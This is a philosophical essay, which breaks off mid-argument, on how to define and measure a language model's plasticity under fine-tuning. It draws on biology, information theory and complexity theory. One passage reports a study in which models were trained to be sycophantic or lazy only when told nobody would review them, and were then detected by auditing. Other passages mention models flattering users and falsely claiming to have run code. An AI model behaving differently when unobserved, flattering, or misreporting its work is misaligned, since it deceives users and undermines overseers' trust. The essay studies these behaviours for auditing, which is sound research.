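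Brown faces almost the same argument about time as the argument from unlimited training. Over infinite time, she writes, the monkeys were just as likely as the apes to evolve unequal limbs, because the genetic link between their limbs could also have loosened eventually. An account without a time span would therefore make the two populations equally evolvable, which seems wrong. She responds by adding a time span to the claim rather than concluding that evolvability is unreal.

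She is unsure how to measure the time, but she rejects counting generations. A population may be more evolvable because it breeds faster, and counting generations would hide that advantage. Researchers could make a similar mistake with models. Suppose they train two models until each reproduces the training examples equally well. This takes one model 200 steps and the other 2,000, and both models' refusal rates fall by 20 points. Comparing the models after "training to the same standard" would show no difference between them, even though the first model's refusal rate fell ten times as fast per step.

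None of these accounts gives a single normal time span. Brown thinks the right measure of time probably varies with the explanation a biologist wants. Brigandt and colleagues expect research on evolvability to address varied questions at different levels and time scales. *The Conceptual Roles of Evolvability across Evolutionary Biology* describes five activities in which biologists use the concept: setting a research agenda, characterization, explanation, prediction and control. Villegas and Morales Carbonell argue instead that the explanatory context determines whether biologists are justified in treating evolvability as a disposition at all. Even if they are right, a particular claim about evolvability could still be true or false regardless of what anyone wants to explain.

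The time span also changes which physical facts matter to evolvability. Over a few generations, according to Pélabon and colleagues, evolvability depends mostly on additive genetic variance, roughly the variation that offspring inherit directly. Over tens to hundreds of generations, mutation, selection, migration and chance alter that variance, and over still longer periods the developmental processes that produce it evolve too. A biologist who asked for the evolvability of a fish species without specifying a time span would be conflating these quantities.

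Evolutionary geneticists have one standard that does not depend on a particular study. They divide a trait's additive genetic variance by the square of its average value, which gives the proportional change to expect in one generation if selection on the trait is as strong as selection on fitness itself. The medians in Pélabon and colleagues' table are 0.23% for traits of bodily form, at which rate a trait would double in about 300 generations, and 0.65% for growth traits, or about 107 generations. This strength of selection is a convenient unit in the theory, but that does not show that selection is normally that strong. Researchers could also agree on a unit of training for models, which would make their comparisons fairer but would not show that any amount of training was normal.

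### The developer's usual post-training

Post-training, which turns a pre-trained model into an assistant, is the nearest thing a model has to an upbringing, so it is a natural candidate for the normal range. If post-training is the normal range, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro's result would simply show that the web copy is more plastic than the safety copy, because supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation are both common stages of post-training.

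Post-training is supposed to create a character, but people usually judge how stubborn someone is after their character has formed. By the standard of post-training, almost any pre-trained model is very plastic, much as almost any infant is good at picking up a language. A finished model does sometimes go through more post-training, as when OpenAI's 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter its users. Such updates would be a better candidate for the normal range than the whole of post-training, though they are fewer and less regular.

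Developers also differ in how much fine-tuning they normally do. Suppose one uses 20,000 examples and another uses 2 million, and each developer's usual training lowers its own model's refusal rate by 10 points. If each developer's practice sets the standard for its own models, the two models are equally plastic. Yet the second model might lose only 1 point when trained on the first developer's 20,000 examples. Counting generations has the same problem, because the unit hides the difference that the comparison should reveal. A single standard based on all developers' practice would avoid this, but someone would then have to decide whether a small laboratory's unusual method counts as much as a large company's routine.

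### What ordinary customers do

Customers usually fine-tune a model after its developer has finished with it, so their training is more like the influences of adult life. An advantage of this candidate is that the frequency of each kind of run could supply the weights for an average. An investigator could draw 10,000 fine-tuning jobs at random from last year's records, repeat them on each model and average the changes. Another investigator with different aims would have to use the same records.

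The problem is that common training may never push against the behaviour in question. Suppose that 9,990 of the 10,000 jobs contain only polite text. If the model is still polite after every one of those jobs, that is very weak evidence that its politeness is hard to change. Pélabon and colleagues mention a similar puzzle about horseshoe crabs, whose form has changed little since the Jurassic. Biologists have not settled whether natural selection kept the form in place or the crabs had little capacity to evolve. The ten rude jobs would better test whether the model stays polite, but a standard based on frequency gives them almost no weight.

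A defender could restrict the range to ordinary fine-tuning jobs that push against the behaviour. That would be closer to how people judge each other, since nobody calls a man stubborn for keeping an opinion that no one has challenged. But each behaviour would then need its own range, which might be nearly empty for behaviours that customers don't want to change.

The usual training is also not always the training that a thing's nature makes normal. The philosopher Ruth Millikan makes this point about biological functions. Very few sperm cells fertilise an egg, but fertilisation is what happens under biologically normal conditions, because earlier successes explain why sperm cells exist. A designer's intention can similarly determine what is normal for a manufactured object. A developer might design a model for fine-tuning on up to 5,000 examples, even if most customers use 50 or never fine-tune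 it. The records of use and the design would then give two normal ranges for the same model.

### Change by evidence and argument

The third difference between surgery and ordinary life was that surgery gives a person no reason to change. Alfred Mele develops this difference in *Autonomous Agents* (1995). He imagines Ann, a philosopher who works very hard because she values hard work, and Beth, an equally gifted colleague who values other things as well. Their dean wants more work from Beth, so he has brainwashers secretly give her values like Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann. But Ann came to her values partly by living with and reflecting on them, while the brainwashing bypassed Beth's capacities to control her mental life, including her capacity to assess and revise her values.

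The distinction suggests a principled range, in which only training that works through a model's assessment of reasons would count towards its plasticity. Training that bypasses that assessment would be like surgery. Much existing fine-tuning seems to bypass it. A model trained on neutral-looking data from a sycophantic teacher became sycophantic too, although the data contained no argument for flattery. Lu and colleagues aimed only at helpfulness, but their preference optimisation also lowered refusal.

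There is a general argument that all fine-tuning bypasses reasons. In a gradient update, the training program calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the probability of the target text, or some reward, and then changes the weights accordingly. The calculation has the same form whether the text is true or false, well or badly argued. No step requires the model to judge the text before the weights change.

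This argument would also imply that people aren't persuaded by reasons, since a physiologist could describe human persuasion without mentioning them. A sound argument changes someone's mind partly by changing connections between brain cells, and the chemistry of those connections has the same form for sound and unsound arguments. Describing this mechanism doesn't settle whether the person's grasp of the argument made a difference. The same should hold for a model, so the question is whether the quality of the reasons affects the outcome.

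Researchers could test this with three copies of a model that rates a certain bridge design as safe. They would train one copy on a correct calculation showing that the design is unsafe, one on a calculation of the same length with a plain mistake in it, and one on the bare conclusion. They would then ask all three about bridges, wording the questions differently from the training text. If the copies change equally, the argument made no difference. If the copy trained on the correct calculation changes most, and also becomes less likely to rate other bridges with the same flaw as safe but still rates sound ones as safe, the reasons probably mattered. This result would not be conclusive, because a correct calculation may simply resemble more of the pre-training text.

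Another procedure has a better claim to work through reasons. The researchers put the argument in the model's prompt, without changing any weights, and ask the model to reconsider. They then train it on its own revised answer so that the change outlasts the conversation. This is a little like a person who decides to get up earlier and then makes it a habit. The comparison fails if the developer keeps only the revised answers it likes, because the developer's preference then determines what the model learns. Critics who deny that models have reasons will reject both procedures, because they see sensitivity to good arguments as only one more pattern in a model's output.

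Even if some gradient updates work through reasons, responsiveness over this range is a narrower trait than plasticity. Stubbornness is resistance to good arguments, since a person who resists only bad ones is firm. A model that changed only in response to sound arguments would therefore count as plastic over this range. But if a security team trained it on thousands of examples that contained no arguments and it didn't change, they would call it rigid, and so would most researchers who study fine-tuning. So the range that best explains the word "stubborn" leaves out most of the training that claims about plasticity cover.

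### Conditions that people make

The main objection to the normal-range view is that people decide what is normal for a model. Developers choose their post-training methods, set the price of fine-tuning and limit what customers may do, all for their own purposes, and they revise these choices every year. The invented model A resisted 100 examples of flattery but not 10,000. If customers typically use 100 examples this year, A is steady. If cheaper computing makes 10,000 typical in two years, A will be highly plastic, even if its weights have not changed. Plasticity therefore still seems to depend on someone's purposes, now the developers' instead of the investigator's.

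The best reply is that a fact can depend on some people's purposes without depending on the purposes of the person stating it. Bakers and shoppers determine the price of bread for their own reasons, but an economist can't lower it just by wanting it to be lower. People also shape the ordinary conditions of human life, through schools, laws and customs that change over time. A claim that model A is steady under the fine-tuning that most customers did in a given year is true or false regardless of who makes it, and the only qualification it needs is the date.

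It is also not strange that A could become more plastic while its weights stay the same. Jennifer McKitrick argues that some dispositions depend on surroundings, and gives the example of a key that loses its power to open a certain door when someone changes the lock, though the key itself hasn't changed. Love reaches a similar conclusion about evolvability. A defender of the normal range can accept that plasticity depends partly on things outside the model.

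The reply shows that a range can be man-made without making the claim relative to the speaker's interests, but it doesn't show which range is normal. The developer's updates, the customers' jobs and the changes that work through reasons are all matters of fact, and one model can be plastic over one of these ranges and rigid over another. A speaker who says only "plastic" hasn't chosen among them. If she chooses the customers' jobs because she is interested in customers, her purpose sets the standard that normality was supposed to set.

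Researchers might agree on one normal range of training, and people would then know what "plastic" meant without further explanation, as they do with "stubborn". But the convention for "stubborn" rests on conversation, praise and blame, which have shaped people for a very long time. Fine-tuning practice changes while a model is still in use, so comparing models from different years would still require an explicit choice of range. If each model were tested under the practice of its own year, the newer one could look more plastic merely because customers had begun to train more intensively.

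## The view that plasticity can be measured without choosing a class

If researchers could measure a model's plasticity from its present state, nobody would need a purpose or a normal range to single out a class of training runs. Many physical properties are like this. A spring that stretches 2 centimetres under a force of 10 newtons stretches 4 centimetres under 20, so an engineer who divides the force by the stretch gets a stiffness of 5 newtons per centimetre both times. Within limits, the stiffness she measures does not depend on the force she chooses.

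The same division fails for the invented models A, B and C. Model C gains 0.3 points of flattery per example over 100 examples, 0.033 over 1,000 and 0.0036 over 10,000. Over the same numbers of examples, model A gains 0, 0.015 and 0.009 points per example. A counterpart to stiffness would need a better measure of the change or of the training. The main candidates are how far the weights move, how far the outputs move, and how much information the model absorbs.

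### Distance between weights

An experimenter doesn't need to write any test questions to measure how far a model's weights move. On this proposal, a model is plastic if a small movement of its weights changes its behaviour a lot.

Researchers found a problem with this idea while studying why neural networks do well on new data. Training reduces a measure of error called the loss. A trained network sits at a flat minimum if the loss barely rises when the weights change a little, and at a sharp minimum if it rises steeply. A popular hypothesis was that flat minima explained good performance on new data. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) that one can make a minimum sharper or flatter without changing anything the network does.

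Their argument uses the rectifier, or relu, a component that leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative numbers into zero. The smallest example has two weights:

f(x) = w₂ · relu(w₁ · x)

If both weights are 1, an input of 3 gives an output of 3. If w₁ is 10 and w₂ is 0.1, the first weight turns 3 into 30 and the second turns it back into 3. The two networks give the same output for every input. Adding 0.1 to w₂ moves the weights the same distance in both networks, but it raises the first network's output from 3 to 3.3 (10%) and the second's from 3 to 6 (100%).

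Any positive number could replace 10, so this sensitivity can be made as large as one likes. Dinh and colleagues proved this for a common measure of sharpness based on the curvature of the loss. They also showed that another measure, the volume of the region around a minimum where the loss stays nearly constant, is infinite for every minimum they considered, so all of them are equally flat by that measure. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) treats the result as a reason to doubt simple curvature-based definitions, and adds that both sharp and flat networks can generalise perfectly on synthetic tasks.

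The same trick works in language models, since multiplying one of the two matrices in a LoRA module by 10 and dividing the other by 10 leaves their product unchanged. Relative distance doesn't solve the problem either, because it didn't distinguish Lu and colleagues' web copy from their safety copy.

The rescaling affects ordinary training, so it is not just a matter of notation that a good measure of plasticity should ignore. Plain gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to that weight's effect on the loss. Suppose the input to both networks is 1, the loss falls by one unit for each unit that the output rises, and the learning rate is 0.001. In the first network, both weights go from 1 to 1.001, and the output rises by 0.2%. In the second, w₂ goes from 0.1 to 0.11 and w₁ hardly moves, so the output rises by 10%, fifty times as much as in the first.

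Many popular training programs adjust their steps so that all weights move by similar amounts. If every weight moves by 0.001, the first network's output rises by 0.2% and the second's by 1%, only five times as much.

The rescaling is therefore a problem for a defender of the view. If her measure is unaffected by it, the two networks count as equally plastic, although they respond very differently to gradient descent. If her measure is affected, she has to decide whether the second network is fifty times as plastic or five, and that depends on the training program. Dinh and colleagues mention the mathematician Shun-ichi Amari's way of avoiding this, which is to measure a step in the weights by how much it changes the network's behaviour. Training that used Amari's measure would move both outputs equally, at least for small steps. But anyone who adopted it for this reason would be choosing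 a training method, and most fine-tuning uses others.

### Distance between outputs

Since the trouble comes from the weights, an experimenter could compare outputs directly. A language model gives a probability to every possible answer, and the usual way to compare two sets of probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P(y) is the probability of answer y after training and Q(y) its probability before, then

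KL(P‖Q) = sum over all answers y of P(y) × log₂(P(y) / Q(y))

The result is in bits and is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose a model praises a weak essay half the time and criticises it half the time before training, and praises it 90% of the time after training. The divergence is 0.9 × log₂(1.8) + 0.1 × log₂(0.2), or about 0.53 bits. Measured in the other direction, from before to after, it is 0.74 bits, so an experimenter has to specify the direction. Rescaling the weights doesn't change the result, because it leaves every output the same.

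These figures are for a single prompt, and a comparison between models can depend on which prompts are used. Suppose training shifts model A by 0.5 bits on essay prompts only, and model B by 0.2 bits on programming questions only. If half the test prompts are essay prompts and half are programming questions, A has the larger average shift, 0.25 bits against 0.10. If a tenth are essay prompts and the rest are programming questions, B has the larger average shift, 0.18 bits against 0.05. The experimenter therefore has to choose how to weight prompts, just as she would have to weight training runs. Including every possible prompt would not avoid this choice, because there are infinitely many and nearly all of them are gibberish.

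KL divergence also compares a model before and after a run. It is a good way to calculate D(m, i), the size of the change that run i makes in model m, and is less arbitrary than a flattery score. But it does not help anyone choose i.

### Information absorbed in training

In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) use information theory to propose what they call a universal measure of plasticity for agents. An agent here is anything that is influenced by past observations and acts to influence later ones. The measure is roughly how much information flows from what an agent observes to what it does. According to *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026), which builds on their work, the definition is relative to a set of environments, a window of time for the observations and another for the actions.

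To apply this measure to fine-tuning, one would have to count the training program as part of the agent, because saved weights do not change by themselves. The environments would then be streams of training data, and a set of such streams is an intervention class. The measure is universal in that it applies to every kind of agent, but someone still has to choose which environments count.

A more practical proposal measures what a model takes in from a particular set of examples. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, start from the fact that one can express the loss on an example in bits. If a model gives the right answer a probability of one half, its loss is 1 bit, and if it gives it one eighth, the loss is 3 bits. Their calculation runs as follows:

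1. Record the model's loss on the first example before training on it.
2. Train on that example, then record the loss on the second before training on that one, and continue through all n examples.
3. Add up the recorded losses.
4. Finish the training, with further passes through the data if desired, and measure the average loss on new examples of the same kind.
5. Multiply this final loss by n and subtract it from the sum.

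The difference is the excess description length:

EDL = (sum of the losses before training on each example) − n × (final test loss)

Donoway and colleagues explain it with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of the starting model and the training program. Both have the questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends Bob the answers one at a time, using a shorter code the better the current model predicts the answer, and after each one they both train their copies in the same way. The sum is the total length of her messages. The subtracted part is the total length of the messages she would need to send the answers to n new questions using the finished model. The difference is the information that training has moved out of the examples and into the weights.

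Excess description length has a clear advantage over distance in weights because it counts only what helps with new examples. If the answers are random choices among four options, each takes 2 bits to encode during training, and new ones still take 2 bits afterwards. The excess description length is therefore zero on average, however far the weights move while the model memorises the answers.

However, it does not remove the dependence on training. G and H are two new invented models, each with an average loss of 3 bits before training. A developer trains both on the same four examples, once at a high learning rate and once at a low one. The last column shows the bits absorbed divided by the fall in average loss, so a low figure means the model improves a lot for each bit it absorbs.

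| Model and rate | Losses before each example | Sum | Final loss | Bits absorbed | Fall in loss | Bits absorbed per bit of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G, high | 3, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| H, high | 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| G, low | 3, 2.8, 2.6, 2.4 | 10.8 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| H, low | 3, 2.9, 2.9, 2.8 | 11.6 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

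At the high learning rate, G needs about half as many bits as H for each bit of improvement, but at the low rate it needs more than H. Changing only the learning rate therefore reverses the models' order on this measure. Their order doesn't reverse on every measure, since G's loss falls further than H's at both rates. The definition allows such a reversal, but whether it happens in real models would have to be tested by experiment.

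Donoway and colleagues do not claim otherwise. Their definition includes the training algorithm, meaning the update method, the learning rate and every other setting that affects the updates. They state that the same data and starting weights can give different values under different algorithms, and that researchers who compare models should hold the algorithm fixed. They regard this dependence as a strength, because training methods differ in how efficiently they extract information from data. They are right, but it means that excess description length is a property of a model and a training run together. It can be negative if the learning rate is high enough to make training unstable, since the finished model may predict new examples worse than the original did.

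### Eliciting an ability and teaching a new one

The choice of class could be harmless if there were a large gap between the amounts of information that easy and hard changes require. Suppose every change that one might want to make in a model required either less than 100 bits or more than 10,000. A limit of 200 bits would then separate the easy changes from the hard ones in the same way as a limit of 5,000. An investigator would still have to choose a limit, but the choice would hardly ever affect the answer.

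Such a gap is most plausible between eliciting an ability the model already has and teaching it a new one. A pre-trained model that can add may still respond to "What is 2 + 2?" by remarking that this is a simple addition problem. One example with the answer "4" can be enough to establish which kind of response the developer wants, while a model that cannot add needs far more training.

*Bits That Count* (2026), the experimental companion to Donoway and colleagues' theory, measures excess description length on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. It finds that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable standard, and sometimes takes only a single example. In their preview of the experiments, Donoway and colleagues list Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 14 billion weights,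 and a model trained on simple stories. As the data grew, the information absorbed per token fell steadily when training elicited an ability, but rose at first when training taught one.

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment that controlled what a model knew. The researchers first taught it a skill, such as multiplication, and then measured how much information was required for a task that used the skill. According to the preview, the earlier teaching cut the requirement by a factor of about 10 to 100 and made the task look like elicitation. This is good evidence that prior knowledge causes the difference.

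The same experiment gives a reason to doubt that the gap is empty. Training on multiplication moved the task from the side that needs many bits to the side that needs few, so a model with half as much practice would presumably fall somewhere in between. The preview's other figures also leave only a modest gap. LoRA began to do clearly worse than full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per adjustable number when eliciting and at more than 1 when teaching. For a LoRA module with 65,536 adjustable numbers, that is roughly 660 to 6,600 bits against more than 65,000. Donoway and colleagues describe the thresholds as about a hundredfold apart, but the nearest ends of the two ranges differ only by a factor of ten. They say that the thresholds' theoretical basis and precise values remain open.

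An earlier paper, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), trained only a small, randomly chosen set of a model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) and compared the result with full fine-tuning. Training between 10 and 100 parameters could recover up to half of the performance gap between the pre-trained model and the fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. If a model scored 20 before training and 80 after full fine-tuning, recovering half of the gap would bring it to 50, and recovering 95% would bring it to 77.

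A smooth, S-shaped logistic curve fitted the relation between parameters and performance, so there is no point at which the ability suddenly counts as elicited. Raising the performance target from 50% to 95% takes about a hundred times as many parameters, and the later experiments found an equally large factor between eliciting an ability and teaching it. The two factors are in different units and can't be compared directly, but they suggest that an investigator's choice of target can matter as much as whether the model already had the ability.

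Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, try to draw the boundary between elicitation and creation without experiments of their own. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so the boundary cannot depend on what was possible before training. They define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can produce in practice within finite budgets. Training that makes behaviours inside this set more likely is elicitation, and training that changes the set is creation.

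They analyse training as a trade-off between reward and KL divergence from the original model, which has the same mathematical form as free energy in physics. If y and z are two possible answers to a prompt, the best compromise satisfies

new odds of y against z = old odds × exp((reward of y − reward of z) / β)

where β is the penalty for moving away from the original model. Suppose a model flatters 1% of the time and gives a candid answer otherwise, and flattery earns one more unit of reward. With β at 0.5, the model ends up flattering about 7% of the time, and with β at 0.1, more than 99%. The behaviour does change abruptly, somewhere near β = 0.22, but β is a setting that the developer chooses. A behaviour that started out rarer would change at a lower value of β.

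The boundary of the accessible support also moves with the budget. An answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has about a 1% chance of appearing in 100 attempts and is almost certain to appear in 100,000. Li and Liu distinguish behaviours that are already common, those that are rare but appear in repeated sampling, those that lie behind a series of unlikely steps, and those that the model cannot reach at all. They say that which of these regions a behaviour falls in depends on the base model, the method of generating answers, the way of scoring them and the compute budget. Their distinction helps to explain why some changes are easy to make, but nobody can apply it without first choosing a budget.

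### From abilities to character traits

Most of this work concerns abilities, and applying it to traits such as honesty or flattery requires several assumptions. One is that a model can lack a trait in the way it can lack an ability. But nearly any competent model can write a flattering review if a user asks for one. Training it to flatter without being asked therefore elicits something it can already do, and would count as eliciting rather than teaching for models A, B and C alike.

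A second assumption is that the change in the trait shows up in the loss on the training examples. Excess description length measures how much better a model predicts more examples of the kind it trained on, so it could completely miss a side effect such as the loss of refusal in Lu and colleagues' experiment. Donoway and colleagues also analyse only supervised fine-tuning. They leave for later work preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, which do much to shape a model's character.

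The amount of training a change takes may also depend on its direction, because some changes have to overcome an existing tendency. Training a candid model to flatter is one example. A model that can't multiply, however, usually has no settled habit of multiplying wrongly.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, apply the few-parameters test to traits by asking instead whether a model already behaves a certain way in circumstances an auditor has not found. They trained five models to show a fault, such as sycophancy or laziness, only when the instructions indicated that nobody would review the answers. For each, they also trained a control that always behaved well. Using ten standard attacks, which try to force a model out of its usual behaviour, they could not distinguish the faulty models from the controls.

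The researchers then trained each pair on 450 open examples of the fault, letting only a fraction of the parameters change. With 5% adjustable, every faulty model showed its fault more strongly than its control after 100 steps. With too few adjustable parameters, neither model learned anything, and with too many, both learned the fault and the gap between them closed. The gap was largest at 3 to 10% of parameters for most faults, and at 10 to 50% for laziness.

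The test also worked on behaviours that nobody had planted. An earlier search through many prompts had found some that made an openly available Qwen model with 35 billion weights falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues trained the model on all three behaviours. For false claims, training only 5% of the LoRA parameters produced 64% of the score that training all of them did. For each of the other two behaviours, it produced 0%.

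These results are the best support for the idea that a trait can be latent in a model's state and a suitable measurement can reveal it. They also confirm, with real models and a different limit, that differences between models disappear at both extremes of training. The intermediate range is the best one for an auditor's purpose, which is to find hidden faults. It was not the same for every fault, and it doesn't seem to be fixed even for a single model and behaviour. In one comparison, Google's Gemma 3 needed 15 to 25% of the LoRA parameters to express as much distress as it did with all of them, while in another about 5% was enough. These points count against the argument that the range is a discovery because nobody decided that models would separate there. Kane and colleagues have not established how often the test gives false alarms or misses a fault.

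### Kolmogorov complexity and the choice of language

Even if every measure depends on a choice, the dependence might be harmless. A famous example from mathematics is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them. A million random digits have high complexity because no program that prints them is much shorter than one that lists them all. The exact length depends on the programming language, and no language is uniquely correct.

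The invariance theorem limits how much this matters. For any two general-purpose languages U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every string s,

|K_U(s) − K_V(s)| ≤ c

The proof uses an interpreter for V written in U, which turns any V program into a U program when placed in front of it. The interpreter has the same length whatever the string, and the same argument works in the other direction. Suppose both interpreters are at most 10,000 bits long. Changing the language then shifts each string's complexity by at most 10,000 bits, so a string that is 50,000 bits more complex than another in U is also more complex in V. If they differ by only 5,000 bits in U, the order may reverse in V.

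*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to adapting language models. It defines the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model's weights to reach a target score on the task. The program may contain training examples, changes to the weights or a prompt. The paper proves that changing the programming language alters this length by at most a constant. If the task is flattery, this length is very close to a measure of plasticity that does not depend on any class of training runs.

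Measuring the length of the shortest program also handles the case of copying another model's file over the original. A program that contains 8 billion weights at 16 bits each is 128 billion bits long, whereas Vergara-Browne and colleagues found programs of about 1.2 million bits, or 151 kilobytes, that adapted models to strong performance on some tasks. The shortest program would therefore never copy a whole model if a small adjustment was enough, so the measure would not need a special rule to exclude copying.

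But program length doesn't measure what people mean by plasticity under fine-tuning, because prompts count as programs. The 36-character (288-bit) prompt "Praise everything the user shows you" would turn most assistants into flatterers. Even with a few lines of code added to load the model, nearly all assistants would have the same very low complexity for flattery, including those that resist thousands of training examples. An investigator could count only programs that train the weights, but she would then have chosen a class.

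The constant is also large enough that changing machines could reverse the order of two models, if the change affected them differently. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use the programming language Python and do not count its libraries, the ready-made code that programs call on, toward a program's length. On a machine without those libraries, a program that trains a model might have to include much of that code, which could easily take more than 151 kilobytes. The theorem allows a shift of that size. Experimenters can also report only the shortest program they have found, because no procedure can calculate the shortest length in general.

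A target score is also necessary. Vergara-Browne and colleagues call a model adaptable to a task, for a given program length and score, if some program no longer than that length reaches the score. They looked for a principled length and score at which to call adaptation superficial, concluded that there does not seem to be one, and studied the whole trade-off between length and performance.

A more relevant theorem would be a counterpart to the invariance theorem for training methods. Let N_S(m) be the fewest examples that training method S needs to bring model m to some target, such as flattering 90% of the time. The theorem would state that, for any two methods S and T, there is a constant c such that |N_S(m) − N_T(m)| ≤ c for every model m. The constant would also have to be small compared with the usual differences between models in the number of examples needed. Without that condition,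 the theorem would be trivial for any finite collection of models that both methods can bring to the target, because c could be the largest difference between the two methods on those models. Kolmogorov's theorem is not trivial in this way because strings can grow without limit while the constant stays the same.

The proof for programming languages depends on one language being able to imitate any other using an interpreter of fixed length. Training methods generally can't imitate each other this way. If a model can reach the target only through a change too complex for rank-8 LoRA, full fine-tuning may need 1,000 examples while LoRA never succeeds, so no constant bounds the difference. One could restrict the theorem to methods that can imitate each other, but someone would have to show that commonly used methods can.

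Nobody seems to have proved a theorem of this kind. The nearest result in Donoway and colleagues' theory is that, as the amount of data grows without limit, the excess description length per example approaches the gap between the finished model's losses on training examples and on new ones, under any method that learns well enough. If the model does equally well on both, the gap is zero. The measure then doesn't depend on the training method, but only because it is zero for every model.

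## The view that a response curve should replace the single trait

No theorem shows that training methods are interchangeable, so any single figure for a model's plasticity depends on the training runs used to measure it. On the fourth view, a researcher should instead report the model's response curve, which records how much its behaviour changes under each of many training runs.

Pharmacologists similarly plot a drug's effect against its dose, and they have separate words for two features of the curve. A drug is potent if a small dose works, and it has high efficacy if some dose produces a large effect. One painkiller can be more potent than another and still relieve less pain at its best dose.

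For a model m and a behaviour the researcher names, the curve gives D(m, i) for every run i in a class. A model therefore has one curve for flattery and another for refusal. A firm and a security team that measure the same behaviour over the same runs will get the same curve, apart from chance, even if they want to answer different questions. According to this view, a further choice enters only when someone reduces the curve to one number, such as its highest point or its average.

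A developer trains three new hypothetical models, J, K and L, on flattering examples and records what percentage of each model's answers to a fixed set of questions change.

| Model | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 10 | 60 | 95 |
| K | 30 | 40 | 95 |
| L | 5 | 30 | 90 |

L changes less than J and K at every budget. J and K are harder to compare, because K changes more at 100 examples, J changes more at 1,000, and they tie at 100,000.

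### Norms of reaction

Biologists have long used such curves, called norms of reaction, to show how the traits produced by one genotype (an organism's set of genes) vary across a range of environments. The geneticist Lewontin (1974), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, argued that biologists who want to know how genes and environments produce a trait should study these norms. He was criticising the analysis of variance, a statistical method that divides the variation in a population into parts due to genetic differences, environmental differences, and their interaction. Heritability is the genetic part as a share of the total.

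Lewontin writes that if two men lay bricks, one can measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. But if one man only prepares mortar and his partner only sets bricks in it, it makes no sense to work out each man's share of the wall from the amounts of mortar and brick it contains. Genes and environments work together in the same way, so nobody can divide one person's height between them. The analysis of variance divides the differences between people instead, but the result depends on which genotypes and environments the population contains.

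One of his imaginary graphs plots a trait against temperature for two genotypes whose curves cross. Their averages are equal if all temperatures count equally, and he sees "no a priori way" to rank them. But if the population lives mostly at low temperatures, the analysis will show one genotype as clearly superior, with hardly any interaction. That result is correct for those temperatures but wrong about the two genotypes in general.

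The same thing happens with J and K. Suppose developers train equal numbers of copies of each, half on 100 examples and half on 1,000. Both models then change 35% of their answers on average. The total variance, which is the average squared distance from the overall mean, is 325. The number of examples accounts for 225 of this, its interaction with the model for the other 100, and the difference between the models' averages for none. If instead nine runs in ten use 100 examples, J's average falls to 15% and K's to 31%, and the difference between the models accounts for 64 out of a total variance of 181, or 35%. If every run uses 100 examples, that difference accounts for all of the variance, although neither model's response curve has changed.

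This would not happen if the curves were parallel, because K would then change more than J by the same amount, say 20 points, under any mixture of runs. Geneticists call this additivity, and Lewontin argues that they often assume it without evidence. He cites an experiment by Dobzhansky and Spassky on the survival of fruit fly larvae at 16.5, 21 and 25.5 °C. A few genotypes did badly at every temperature, but most varied, and many of their curves crossed. Language models also differ in how they respond to extra data. In *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (2026), raising the number of training examples from 1,000 to 3,482 on one subject, or to 6,984 on another, helped the model ALLaM fairly consistently but had mixed effects on other models.

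### A local result can still be true

The philosopher Sesardic replied in *Heritability and Causality* (1993) that critics had "greatly exaggerated" these difficulties. Oftedal, in *Heritability and Genetic Causation* (2005), separates four claims in Sesardic's reply: a result that holds only locally can still identify a cause; researchers can extend it to similar environments even without additivity; additivity is not as rare as Lewontin supposed; and heritability is useful in some research, such as finding which factors in cancer deserve further study.

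Oftedal accepts that a local result can identify a cause, because scientists often find causes by holding the background fixed and seeing what makes a difference. She thinks heritability may be useful for modest purposes. But she finds that Sesardic gives no empirical evidence that additivity is common in complex human behaviour, and she doubts that researchers can tell when two environments are similar enough, since differences that look small may have large effects.

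Egeland (2023), in *Heritability and Etiology*, defends the local approach by arguing that we can know sugar causes diabetes even though nobody has studied its effect under every possible condition. He argues that how far a local result generalises is an empirical question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability*, most philosophers of biology still think that heritability is misleading about the causes of human traits.

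Sesardic's point about local causes holds for models. The difference between J and K at 100 examples comes from the models, and a firm that always trains on 100 examples can rely on it. The firm would be wrong only if it concluded that K was more plastic in general, the kind of mistake Lewontin warned about.

Lewontin concedes that nobody can measure norms of reaction for complex human traits, because nobody can raise the same genotype in many environments. Models don't have this problem, because experimenters can copy a model and train each copy differently. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics also object that researchers have no clear idea which environments are relevant to human behaviour. A similar objection applies to models, since someone must decide which training runs to include.

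### An ordering that needs no weights

Once the runs are fixed, some comparisons require no further choice. Let I be a class of training runs. Model m is at least as plastic as model n across I if

D(m, i) ≥ D(n, i) for every run i in I.

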